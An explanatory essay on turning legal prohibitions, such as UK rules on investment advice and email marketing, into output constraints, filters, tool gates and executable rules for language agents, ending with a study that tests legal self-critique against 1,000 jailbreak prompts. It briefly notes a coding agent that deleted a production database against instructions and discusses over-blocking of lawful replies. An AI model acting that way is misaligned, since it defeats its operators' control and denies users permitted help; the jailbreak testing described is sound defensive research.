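# Translating legal and regulatory prohibitions into output constraints for language agents

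## How a legal prohibition differs from an output constraint

Many laws forbid people and companies from saying particular things. In the United Kingdom, a firm without authorisation may not give investment advice, a bank may not tell a customer that it has reported him for suspected money laundering, and a company that holds personal data may not give it to just anyone who asks. Legislators wrote most of these rules with human speakers in mind. Companies now increasingly communicate through *language agents*, which are systems built on a language model that write messages and can also act through tools, such as by sending an email or looking up an account. A company that offers such an agent needs a technical way to keep the agent's messages within the law.

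A *legal prohibition* is a legal rule that forbids a person or company from doing something, usually with conditions and exceptions. An *output constraint* is a technical measure that makes some of an agent's messages or tool calls impossible or less likely. Engineers build output constraints to implement legal prohibitions in software, but a constraint usually covers only part of the prohibition.

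Suppose a 58-year-old customer with £20,000 in savings asks a UK bank's chatbot which fund to buy. The bank's lawyers have told the engineers that the chatbot must not give investment advice. An engineer can put that sentence in the chatbot's instructions, but no program can test a reply against it directly. "Buy the Cautious Fund" looks like advice, "The Cautious Fund charges 0.3% a year" looks like a fact, and "Most of our customers near retirement pick the Cautious Fund" falls between the two. None of these replies contains the word "advice" or any other string that a search could reliably catch. Even a perfect detector of advice would not be enough to determine whether a reply is unlawful, because that depends on who gives the advice, where, and under what licence.

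In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) uses "policy" only for requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them. Her definition excludes regulations such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because someone must first break them down into smaller rules.

### The parts of a prohibition

The UK rule behind the bank example is section 19 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, headed *The general prohibition*. Under it, anyone who carries on a regulated activity in the UK, or purports to, must be authorised or exempt. Section 23 sets out the penalty. *PERG 8.23 Regulated activities*, guidance from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), summarises the rule and adds that the person must be acting by way of business.

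| Part | In the general prohibition | What a program would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Any person, including a company | Which company is behind the chatbot |
| Forbidden act | Carrying on a regulated activity, such as advising on investments, or purporting to | Whether this reply amounts to advice |
| Conditions | In the United Kingdom; by way of business | Where the activity takes place; whether the service is commercial |
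| Exceptions | Authorised persons and exempt persons | The company's regulatory status today |
| Mental state | None in the wording, but a defence for taking all reasonable precautions and exercising all due diligence | Nothing that appears in the reply |
| Sanction | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Nothing; a court imposes it afterwards |

The forbidden act is the only part of the prohibition that concerns the wording of the reply. "Buy the Cautious Fund" is not an offence under section 19 if the bank holds the right authorisation, but the same sentence from an unlicensed start-up's chatbot could be a crime.

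Criminal law usually requires proof of what the offender intended or knew (*mens rea*, or "guilty mind"). Regulatory offences often require less. Strict liability offences need a reduced mental element or none, and may allow a defence such as due diligence (Le Fevre, 2022, *White Collar Crime*). Section 23 appears to follow that pattern, so it would be a weak defence for the bank to say it never meant the chatbot to make the statement, though a record of careful precautions may help.

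Prohibitions that depend on intent raise a different difficulty. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) points out that concepts such as the guilty mind and the "reasonable person" presuppose a human being. He describes two possible responses. Lawyers could adapt the concepts to machines, for example by working out what a "reasonable robot" would do, or engineers could design agents to refrain from anything that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. Output constraints fit the second approach more easily, because a check on a message can't examine the intent behind it. Such a check therefore has to treat the same sentence alike whether the intent is innocent or guilty.

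Borders matter too. Under the US definition, which the federal publishing site govinfo carries in title 15 of the US Code, an investment adviser is a person who "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others" about securities. The definition leaves out most banks, the publishers of genuine newspapers of general circulation, and lawyers whose advice is solely incidental to their practice. So an American bank's chatbot could recommend the Cautious Fund without making the bank an "investment adviser", and so could a newspaper column, while a start-up that charges a subscription for the same sentence may well fall under the statute. (Other American rules may still catch the bank.)

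### What an output constraint tests

The law binds the bank but not the chatbot, which no court can fine or imprison. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on building legal rules into AI systems, notes that AI systems do not currently count as legal actors with rights and duties of their own.

An output constraint is a test on a proposed message or tool call, *y*, given whatever context the test can read, *k*. This context includes the conversation so far and perhaps the customer's country or a field recording what the company has permission to do. The constraint is a function *T*(*y*, *k*) that returns a verdict such as allow, block or rewrite. Whether the law prohibits *y* depends on *y* and all the relevant facts, *F*, which nearly always include facts missing from *k*. If *k* omits the company's regulatory status, for example,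 no refinement of *T* will recover it. Some constraints have no explicit *T*. Training or instructing a model only changes how likely the model is to write *y* in the context *k*.

### Where a constraint can sit

A *training-time constraint* is part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The *developer*, the company that makes the model, creates the constraint by training on rules, examples or feedback. The *deployer*, the company that offers a service built on the model (here, our bank), often has no access to that process. Kolt and colleagues add that changes to training can cost far more than changes to prompts or filters, and that some kinds of intervention can be updated faster than others when a law is introduced or repealed. Baracaldo compares a language model to a doughnut whose hole training can shrink but no known method can close.

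The *system prompt* is a standing instruction that the deployer places ahead of every conversation. It is the easiest place to put a constraint and can hold any rule that fits into a sentence. This worries Baracaldo, who calls the practice "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Kolt, however, reports that explicitly telling an agent to comply with the relevant law improves its compliance in some cases, though his evidence comes from unpublished projects by his own research group.

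*Constrained decoding* restricts a language model's output as the model writes it. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ, and the probability of choosing that token is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. Setting a forbidden token's score to minus infinity makes its probability zero, so the model must choose a different token. This requires access to the scores, which a deployer has if it runs the model itself but may lack if it rents the model from someone else.

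An *external filter* is a separate program or model that checks an input or output and can block or rewrite it. It can be a simple pattern search, such as one for text formatted like a US social security number, or a second model trained to recognise hateful speech. Baracaldo advises against using a model to check its own inputs or outputs, since whatever misleads it when generating text is likely to mislead it during the check too.

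A *tool gate* is a check outside the model that allows or refuses a tool call or access to data. Baracaldo recommends a design that was standard in computer security long before chatbots. One component intercepts the call and passes it to another, which looks up the rules in a separate store and returns "grant" or "deny". The interceptor then allows or blocks the call. Because the rules are stored outside the application, the bank can update them without changing the agent. A gate could stop the chatbot from placing an order for a fund or reading the customer's portfolio, but it cannot block advice that the chatbot writes in its reply.

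### Hard and soft constraints

A *hard constraint* rules out every output that matches a formal description, while a *soft constraint* only makes forbidden outputs less likely. External filters can be hard, like a pattern search, or soft, like a trained classifier. Training and system prompts impose soft constraints.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, a document meant to shape the model's behaviour, lists "hard constraints", which are rules that the company wants the model never to break. As long as only training enforces them, they are soft constraints in the sense used here. Kolt observes that the list does not include compliance with legal rules.

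Baracaldo distinguishes how precise a rule is from how strongly it is enforced. A program can enforce a precise rule, such as a list of forbidden words, without exception. For a vague rule such as "prevent hateful speech", a statistical classifier is about the best anyone can do. She objects to deployers relying on a prompt to enforce a precise rule when a deterministic mechanism is available. That seems right, but legal prohibitions tend to combine precise parts (is this company authorised?) with vague ones (is this advice?), so one rule may need both kinds of constraint.

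Language models do not always obey a prohibition stated in a prompt. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models on 194 Italian cards from *Taboo*, a game in which a player describes a word without using a list of forbidden words. Without any constraint, the small model Gemma 3 4B kept to the rules on 34.0% of cards. This rose to 91.2% with the forbidden words listed in the prompt, and to 98.5% with a ban on the corresponding tokens during decoding. With the prompt alone, the larger gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% when it could reason before answering and 72.2% when it could not. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why such instructions fail, found that another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, often answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and told not to name it. These are small models and stronger ones may well do better, but even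 a 97% success rate in a game does not guarantee that a model will comply in the next conversation.

A hard constraint guarantees only that the output meets the constraint's formal description. Suppose the bank bans the strings "I recommend", "you should buy" and "my advice". The chatbot will never produce them, but it can still write "Someone in your position would be comfortable in the Cautious Fund", which a court might well treat as a recommendation. The ban also blocks "I recommend speaking to an independent adviser", which is probably the most useful thing the chatbot could have told the customer.

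In the Taboo experiment, almost all the failures that remained under the token ban were cases where the model used the target word itself, which was not on the list. With reasoning, the larger model did worse under that ban than under the prompt, 92.3% against 97.4%. Candussio and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions still conveyed the target, by checking whether it was among a judge model's ten likeliest guesses. Gemma's descriptions passed 17.0% of the time under a variant of the ban that backs up and rewrites whenever a forbidden word appears, against 11.3% under prompting. Both figures are low, partly because the models are weak guessers, but the constraint pushed the model into paraphrases that, if anything, conveyed the concept better. Paraphrasing is the aim of the game, but a bank's model that paraphrased unlawful advice would still be giving unlawful advice.

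### Two ways to go wrong

A *constraint failure* occurs when a forbidden output gets through, and *over-blocking* occurs when a constraint suppresses an output that the law allows. Tightening a constraint usually reduces constraint failures but increases over-blocking. In the Taboo study, the ban set in advance covered every token that began with a forbidden stem or was itself the beginning of one, so it sometimes removed harmless words that shared a root.

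The *failure rate* is the share of a stated set of outputs or tests in which the constraint fails, and it depends heavily on which set is chosen. Suppose the bank's chatbot drafts 10,000 replies, of which 200 contain unlawful advice, and a filter catches 95% of the unlawful replies but wrongly blocks 3% of the lawful ones. The ten unlawful replies that reach customers are 5% of the unlawful replies but only 0.1% of all replies. A supplier would presumably prefer to advertise the lower figure. The filter also blocks 294 lawful replies, more than the 190 unlawful ones it stops.

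Measuring over-blocking requires lawful test cases that look unlawful. The multilingual benchmark *BabelSafe* (2026) produces them by giving a language model a specific regulation and a request that violates it, then asking for a variant that keeps most of the wording but breaks no rule. For example, a question about how to carry out a prohibited practice might become a question about why it is prohibited, and a filter that reacts to alarming vocabulary will block both.

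Tests can also overstate how well a constraint works when each question involves only one rule. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), a paper on company chatbots, points out that earlier evaluations were designed this way, whereas customers organise their requests around what they want. Someone asking which fund to buy with money from a joint account may involve the rules on advice and on another person's data at once. A chatbot that passes a separate test for each rule can still fail when both apply.

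### Decisions that come before the engineering

Before anyone writes *T*, someone has to decide which law it stands for and how to interpret that law. Kolt and colleagues list five such design decisions.

The first question is which *jurisdiction's* law applies. Candidates include the places where the system operates, where its servers are, and where the developer, deployer, user or other affected people are. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could draw on geolocation, user information and contracts that name the applicable law, then consult a regularly updated store of that jurisdiction's rules. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to choose. A bank with customers in London and New York can't avoid the question, because the British and American definitions above give different results for the same reply. Applying the strictest rule everywhere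 would be simple but would over-block wherever the law is looser.

The next decision is which areas of law to include, from contract-like private duties to criminal and constitutional law. The bank's lawyers asked about investment advice, but data protection, consumer and discrimination law also apply to the same conversation, even if nobody considered them.

An *interpretive method* is a way of applying a rule to a concrete case. Textualists follow the plain meaning of the rule's words, while purposivists follow its aim. The choice of method measurably affects how language models apply rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five models judge whether replies in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the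 conversations. The researchers then tested twelve interpretive strategies, modelled on those of courts, on the five most disputed rules. They measured disagreement as entropy, −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*), where *P*(*y*) is the share of models giving verdict *y*; it is zero when all agree. Giving the models no strategy produced the most disagreement, or nearly the most, on all five rules, though which strategies helped varied from rule to rule.

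The 20 out of 56 is not a reliable forecast for statutes, because many of the rules were very loose (one required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit") and most legislation comes with definitions and case law. With statutes too, though, a judge model without instructions still applies some reading of the rule. The five models mostly read the rules broadly, which for a prohibition would tend to mean over-blocking.

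*Assurance level* is the choice between a probabilistic specification, such as a maximum failure rate, and a formal guarantee. These correspond closely to soft and hard constraints, and the formal guarantee likewise covers only what someone has formalised. *Enforcement* can come from technical measures, legal sanctions, or both.

Kolt and colleagues call the field that studies such choices *legal alignment*, and they distinguish it from the legal regulation of AI. Regulation imposes requirements on the companies and people who make, distribute and use AI systems. Legal alignment means designing the systems themselves to follow the law, and it can draw on existing law without waiting for new statutes. Its proponents concede that a system might follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. They also concede that strict obedience can do harm, as when a self-driving car refuses to break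 the speed limit in a medical emergency, and that some laws are unjust. Kolt and colleagues therefore treat compliance with law as the minimum for acceptable behaviour.

They also insist that legal alignment is no substitute for regulation, and especially not for liability, because designing a system to comply with the law does not absolve its developer or user. An output constraint may still matter to the company's legal position. If an unauthorised firm's chatbot gave advice and the firm were prosecuted under section 23, it would have to show that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The firm would naturally cite the constraint, and would need *audit evidence* for it, meaning records and test results that let an outsider judge whether the constraint works.

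## Turning regulation text into machine-readable rules

A company can't show that a constraint works until it has stated the rule behind the constraint precisely enough to test. Lawyers and engineers have mostly translated regulations into such rules by hand. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, use language models for most of this work. Their system, Policy→Tests, converts a policy document into a list of structured rules, which other software can turn into filters, tool gates or test questions.

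### From document to rule

Language models do the parts of the job that depend on meaning, and ordinary code does the rest. There are six steps:

1. Code strips out boilerplate and splits the document into passages, each with an identifier that leads back to the source. Single sentences turned out to be too short, because the qualifiers were often in the sentence next door, and overlapping windows produced duplicates. Whole paragraphs worked best.
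2. Code keeps the passages that show signs of a duty, such as "must", "except", a deadline or a named actor. This optional step saves money but misses duties phrased without such words.
3. A model writes each duty as a record with fixed fields. Another model call looks for gaps and contradictions, and a repair call makes the smallest edit that fixes them. A logic solver can also search for pairs of rules that require and forbid the same thing.
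4. The system merges rules that repeat each other.
5. A model decides whether each rule has an objective pass-or-fail test, and where the evidence would come from (the agent's inputs and outputs, its logs, its configuration and so on).
6. For rules that inputs and outputs can settle, a model writes harmless prompts and prompts meant to provoke a violation.

The merging step can drop legal requirements. From Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, the system extracted a duty to verify and document that other data would not suffice for detecting bias, and a duty to keep records stating why sensitive data was necessary. Datla and colleagues merged these into one obligation. A lawyer might keep them separate, since a company could do the analysis and still leave the reasons out of its processing records.

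### One rule worked through

Suppose the bank's agent can send emails as well as chat. Regulation 22 of the UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 forbids a company to send unsolicited marketing emails to individuals who have not consented. Its main exception has three conditions, and all of them must hold. The company got the address while selling the person something or negotiating a sale, the email advertises only the company's own "similar products and services", and the person has had a simple way to opt out, both at the start and in every message since. As a Policy→Tests record, the rule would look roughly like this:

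| Field | What it holds | Entry for regulation 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Document, citation, passage identifier | 2003 Regulations, reg. 22(2)–(3) |
| Scope | Actor, type of data, context | Company; contact details; email marketing |
| Hazard | The harm or risk at issue | Unwanted marketing |
| Conditions | When the rule applies | The email is unsolicited marketing to an individual |
| Exceptions | When it does not | Address from a sale, similar products and an opt-out every time |
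| Requirement | What the actor must do or avoid | Do not send without prior consent |
| Evidence | Any document that the clause itself names as proof | Empty, since the clause names none |
| Severity | Low, medium or high | Medium |
| Testability | Yes or no, a reason, and where to look | Yes; message text and customer database |

Most of these entries are free text, so a program still can't run them. (The compact schema printed in the paper's appendix has no field for conditions or exceptions at all. A filter built from that alone would block every marketing email to a customer who had not consented.) The logical version needs five yes-or-no facts about a message *m*:

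- *M*: it is an unsolicited marketing email to an individual
- *C*: the recipient has consented
- *S*: the address came from a sale or negotiations for one
- *L*: it advertises only similar products of the sender
- *O*: the recipient could opt out every time

The rule is then

Forbidden(*m*) ⇔ *M* ∧ ¬*C* ∧ ¬(*S* ∧ *L* ∧ *O*)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

The agent drafts an email about the Cautious Fund to a woman who once entered the bank's prize draw and never agreed to marketing. *M* is true, while *C* and *S* are false, so the exception does not apply and the email is forbidden.

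The next email tells a man who bought the Cautious Fund last year about a slightly different fund. He has not consented either, but he has not used any of the opt-out links he was sent. *S* and *O* are true and nobody would seriously dispute *L*, so the agent may send the email.

The last email offers the same man home insurance. Only *L* changes, so the formula reduces to ¬*L*, which means the email is forbidden if home insurance is not "similar" to an investment fund. The regulation does not define "similar", and the regulator's guidance uses the test of whether the customer would reasonably expect the message, which is also open to interpretation.

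The record's testability field allows only one yes or no for the whole rule. Either answer would be misleading, because four of the five facts are fairly easy to establish, mostly from the customer database, but the other may need a lawyer.

### How well the extraction works

Datla and colleagues ran the system on parts of the EU AI Act, a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, the US health privacy rule under HIPAA, and Microsoft's internal AI standard.

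| Document | Unique rules | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |
| Total in the paper | 427 | 58.8% | 50 |

(The four documents add up to 385 rules. The total seems to include a fifth set of 42 that the table does not list.)

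The last column matters most for output constraints. Only 50 of the 427 rules, about 12%, concern something that a check on the agent's messages could detect. Many of the others concern things like documentation, which a filter cannot supply. The share is much higher for HIPAA because it mainly restricts what people may disclose.

To judge quality, two people independently annotated each passage and a senior reviewer settled their differences. The two agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule, with a Cohen's κ of 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The system was good at finding the same passages, scoring between 0.75 and 0.84 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. It was much worse at filling in the fields, where average similarity to the human records was between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Datla and colleagues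 write that the rules "closely match strong human baselines", which is fair for locating rules but hard to reconcile with the field scores. Some of the gap may come from differences in wording, and the models the paper names, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini, are small. Still, the paper lists recurring errors that would worry a lawyer: dropped qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions, and blurred distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall".

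To test whether the rules change behaviour, the team also turned three HIPAA rules into output filters, gave an assistant 60 prompts with and without the filters, and had a language model judge the replies. Violations fell from 34% to 5% overall, from 58% to 8% on prompts with disguised requests, and from 42% to 6% on prompts that combined several requests. The effect is large, but the experiment counted only violations, so a filter that refused every request would have had a violation rate of 0%.

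### Exceptions and default logic

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added, but legal conclusions often have to be withdrawn. For example, "the bank may not email this man" seems right until someone finds out that he is a customer. *Default logic* handles this by letting a conclusion stand unless an exception defeats it.

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko built the programming language in *Catala* (2021) on this idea, having found the same pattern of a general case followed by exceptions in US tax law, other parts of US law and other legal systems. In *Beyond Checklists*, Bernabei, Bramante and colleagues use Catala to check products against the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and describe how it evaluates a rule. Each rule has a list of exceptions, a condition and a result. The program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies,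 the program returns that exception's result. If several apply and nobody has ranked them, it stops with a conflict error. If none applies, it returns the rule's result when the condition is met and an empty value otherwise.

In a notation close to theirs, regulation 22 becomes

⟨ ⟨ *S* ∧ *L* ∧ *O* :– allowed ⟩ | *M* ∧ ¬*C* :– forbidden ⟩

with the exception to the left of the bar. All three emails come out as they did under the plain formula. The difference appears when the law changes. In 2025 Parliament created a similar exception for charities. In the plain formula, a programmer has to find the right bracket and rewrite what is inside it. In Catala, the programmer adds one more exception, next to the text of the new paragraph. If a charity then emails a former customer of its shop, both exceptions may apply, and the program halts until someone ranks them, even though both would allow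 the email. This is a nuisance, but a visible one.

Language models can write Catala with some success. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment on French tax law in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's translations were syntactically valid, though this measures only whether the code was well formed. The choice of notation also matters. In *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, Sileno and Marino had models translate 48 simple scenarios into two rule notations and back into English. When they gave GPT-5 mini a notation's formal schema, its translations became more consistent with each other, but the resulting English matched the original less closely.

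### What a solver proves

A *solver* is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas all true. It reports "satisfiable" if it finds such values and "unsatisfiable" if it proves that none exist. To prove that an email is forbidden, an engineer gives the solver the rule, the facts and the statement "this email is *not* forbidden". If these are unsatisfiable together, the prohibition follows in every case. For the home insurance email, with *L* left open, the solver would find "forbidden" and "not forbidden" each satisfiable. This result is correct and useful because it shows that *L* is the one fact a person needs to settle.

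Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, apply a solver to Chinese criminal law. They compile each article into conditions and a penalty range. Two models then extract the facts of a case, one told to maximise the chance of conviction and the other the chance of acquittal. In one case, a man had sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets for 1,000 yuan. The solver went through the drug trafficking clauses from the most severe down, rejected those that required large or medium quantities or serious circumstances, and accepted the last, which has a maximum of three years. The solver checked only that maximum. A language model chose a sentence of two years within it, while the real court had given fourteen months.

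The solver also did not check whether the rule or the facts were correct. If a model had misread two grams as twenty, the solver would have accepted a sentence of more than seven years. The same limit applies to rules for agents, because an engine that enforces the rules will also enforce any mistakes in them. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl and Maisel (2026) translate instructions and policy documents into rules that an external engine applies to an agent's actions. Their rules cover much more of the source text than earlier hand-written rules did. But *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which describes a comparable system, warns that a translating model may omit a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule with no basis in the text.

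Solvers can help to find such mistakes too. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to look for any situation in which the two formulas differ. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, between 45% and 67% of the formulas matched at the first attempt, depending on the model and the body of law. With the best repair method, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules matched. Exceptions were a persistent problem because the English version turned them into positive statements, which the second formula then got backwards. A match doesn't prove that the translation is good, because a condition dropped in the first step will be missing from the later steps too. A separate and rather noisy comparison of the English texts suggested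 that about 16% of the matching rules had still changed in meaning.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compares translations by different models. Nine models each formalised ten EU provisions, and a solver listed the combinations of facts on which any two versions gave different verdicts. Only about half of the comparable pairs agreed on every case. The most striking split concerned the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's race from biometric data. Four versions exempted a system made for the police and four did not, because they differed on whether "lawfully acquired" limits the law enforcement part of the exception. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause. Pointing lawyers to clauses that need a closer look is probably the best use of the method. It can't reveal an error that every model shares, and the models were given only the article itself,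 without the definitions and guidance that a lawyer would consult.

### Errors that run without complaint

Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, catalogues what went wrong when GPT-4 translated four English norms into code. Sometimes the model called functions that do not exist, which is harmless because the code crashes. It left out time limits, and it drifted from the legal formalism into ordinary programming. Worst of all, three of the four translations ran, looked right and encoded the wrong norm:

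- Under the first norm, anyone who was blond or not wearing a tie had to leave the room. The code sent everyone out.
- Another norm required a secretary to write down whatever a manager was obliged to do. The code never checked whether the person was a manager, although the model's own comment beside one test gave the correct answer.
- A satellite had to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the ground, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station counted as touching it.

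Wiles had accepted all three at the time and noticed the errors only when preparing the paper.

The experiment used one model, from January 2024, in one session with no repeats. Current models are far better, and translation into code now works very well for rules that amount to arithmetic with conditions. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. GPT-6's programs got 95% of the test returns right after a single pass, and all of them once the model could correct its code against a separate set of worked returns. GPT-6 got only 66% right when it filled in the returns directly, even with web search.

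Han and colleagues chose forms partly because their instructions need much less interpretation than statutes. They also had completed returns with the correct value for every box, so they could immediately detect any wrong function. Regulation 22 has no such examples. A company could write test emails for most of the regulation's conditions, but it would have to decide what "similar" means before it could specify the expected result for the home insurance email.

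### Which clauses a program can check

Policy→Tests has a model decide whether a rule is testable. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) examines whether models can do this. It splits rules into single conditions, or *predicates*. For example, if a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can count the days, but deciding what is "material" takes judgement. A model *over-claims* when it treats a judgement as something a program can check, which may let violations go unnoticed. It *under-claims* when it sends simple arithmetic to a human or model judge, which wastes money.

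Rhodes had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and two Claude models classify 832 predicates by how checkable they were. The models agreed almost perfectly on easy cases (κ between 0.92 and 0.99), but κ fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 predicates from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokers. GPT-4o understated the checkability of 74% of the checkable predicates, while Llama overstated it for 37% of those that needed judgement. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often without making them more accurate. They were correct on 57.7% of the 71 predicates on which they newly agreed, whereas answering "checkable" every time would have been correct on 74.6%.

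On 73 predicates from the rules of a working credit agent, all four models leaned towards over-claiming, GPT-4o most of all at 71%. Rhodes suggests that such rules look like simple lookups because they mention data fields, such as "customer_consent_logged". But the agent fills in that field itself, so the check would only confirm the agent's own account. The marketing rule has the same problem if the bank's agent can tick the consent box, because testing *C* would not prove that the customer consented.

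His remedy is to take the predicates that all the models label as checkable, write a check for each, and test it. The check must read only fields that the agent cannot alter, respond when those fields change, and give the same result when the record is reworded. On the credit agent's rules, these tests rejected five of the seven predicates that the models had unanimously got wrong. However, the method replaced only 27% of the calls to a judge, compared with 56% for unanimity alone.

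The title overstates the evidence by saying that language models "cannot" draw this boundary. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are now old, and the one reasoning model that Rhodes added was small. Another language model supplied the "correct" answers for the regulatory texts. When a human sorted 53 FINRA rules instead, the models disagreed about as much as before, but all of them leaned towards caution. Stronger models may well do better, but until someone has tested them on the rules in question, a model's judgment that a clause is checkable is weak evidence.

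### Open wording as a choice

Legislators often leave words such as "similar" open on purpose. Wiles observes that vagueness in law is often deliberate, and Datla and colleagues say the same of AI governance frameworks. Legal theorists distinguish *rules*, such as a speed limit, whose content is fixed before anyone acts, from *standards*, such as "drive with reasonable care", whose content is decided when someone judges the conduct afterwards. A standard can cover situations that nobody foresaw, and it is harder to evade because it has no exact limit that people can stay just within. On this view, an engineer who codes "similar" as "in the same product category" has made a decision that Parliament chose to leave to regulators and courts.

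Defenders of executable rules can reply that nobody has to define the open-ended word in code. A program can decide the emails about funds and pass the one about home insurance to a person. Some legal programming languages are designed to leave such questions open. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes one, s(LAW), that returns several answers depending on how the ambiguities are resolved. Either way, the bank also has to decide whether to send the email. If it writes its threshold down, a regulator can read it and object, which is hard to do when the threshold is encoded in a model's weights.

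A company doesn't need a court's permission to be stricter than the law requires. "Same product category" is a narrow reading of the exception and will block some lawful emails, but the bank didn't have to send them. This seems the most persuasive reply, though it works only where silence is lawful. A bank with a duty to warn customers about a risk can't comply by saying nothing.

All of this depends on knowing which words are open, and Rhodes's results are a reason not to let a model decide that while the agent is running. They are less of a reason to give up on executable rules. Rhodes says that whether a condition needs judgement depends on the condition, not the particular case, so a lawyer can mark the open words once, when the company adopts the rule. Datla and colleagues say an experienced annotator needs five to eight minutes per rule. At that rate, all 427 of their rules would take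 between 36 and 57 hours, a modest cost for a bank. Someone must still apply the open words to each message, and if there are too many messages for people to read, a model will have to do it, working from principles instead of formulas.

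## French penal law as a model's guiding principles

A company can show a language model the text of a law instead of translating the law into formulas. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing law could replace the lists of principles that AI companies write for their models. In its method, a model criticises its own answer in the light of relevant articles of the French Penal Code and then rewrites it. The study found a large drop in harmful answers, but it is much less clear that the law caused it.

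### How Statutory AI revises an answer

The researchers picked 14 articles by hand and sorted them into five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of vulnerable people. A classifier model then assigns each prompt to one or more themes, or to none. Next, the model under test answers the prompt without guidance, receives the articles for the assigned themes, criticises its answer and writes a new one.

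The confidentiality theme has only one article, 226-13. It sets a penalty of a year in prison and a €15,000 fine for anyone who discloses confidential information they hold because of their position, their profession or a temporary assignment.

Suppose a receptionist at a French clinic asks an assistant to draft an email telling a patient's employer her diagnosis. The classifier labels the request as confidential information. The model first drafts the email. It then reads Article 226-13 and identifies sending the email as a possible offence, because the receptionist knows the diagnosis only through his job. In its final answer, the model politely declines, cites the article and suggests that the patient send her employer a sick note herself.

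The critique prompt asks whether the first answer could lead to a violation of any of the articles, "even minimally". The revision prompt asks for a version with no harmful or unlawful content. It also requires kindness and empathy, because early revisions sounded strict and almost rude.

Statutory AI revises answers at run time without changing the model's weights. It is a soft constraint, much like an external filter that can rewrite answers, except that the model checks its own work, which Baracaldo advises against.

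### What the experiment found

Delage and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's training, because blunter test prompts no longer worked on recent models. Three models answered the prompts, and each then revised its answers in two ways, with Statutory AI and with Constitutional AI, the method from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues' *Constitutional AI* (2022). Constitutional AI also uses critique and revision, but against general principles about harmlessness, picked at random from a list. It ran for four rounds here, and Statutory AI ran for one. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-5, the main judge, rated harmful, and the average time per prompt.

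| Model | Harmful at first | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI | Time, Constitutional AI | Time, Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 101 s | 44 s |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% | 71 s | 32 s |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% | 151 s | 48 s |

A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated more of the Statutory AI answers harmful (6.8% to 30.3%), but both judges ranked Statutory AI ahead, by 7.7 to 12.5 percentage points.

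Statutory AI saves time by running one round instead of four, but its single round seems to have taken longer than one round of Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues had found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later ones helped less, so one round of Constitutional AI might have been faster than Statutory AI and not much worse than four rounds. Even 44 seconds is a long wait in a chat window, though it would hardly matter for an email.

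### Whether the law made the difference

Statutory AI added more than the articles. Its revision prompt also rules out anything that could encourage harmful acts "even in a fictional or creative context", and asking for a story is one of the most common jailbreaks. The classifier had also already identified the kind of wrongdoing each prompt involved, whereas Constitutional AI drew its principles without regard to the prompt. Either difference might explain a gap of ten points. To isolate the effect of the law, someone would have to rerun the experiment with the same prompts, replacing the articles with just the name of their theme. Delage and colleagues raise this question and mention preliminary evidence that the full articles help, particularly with weaker models, but they give no figures.

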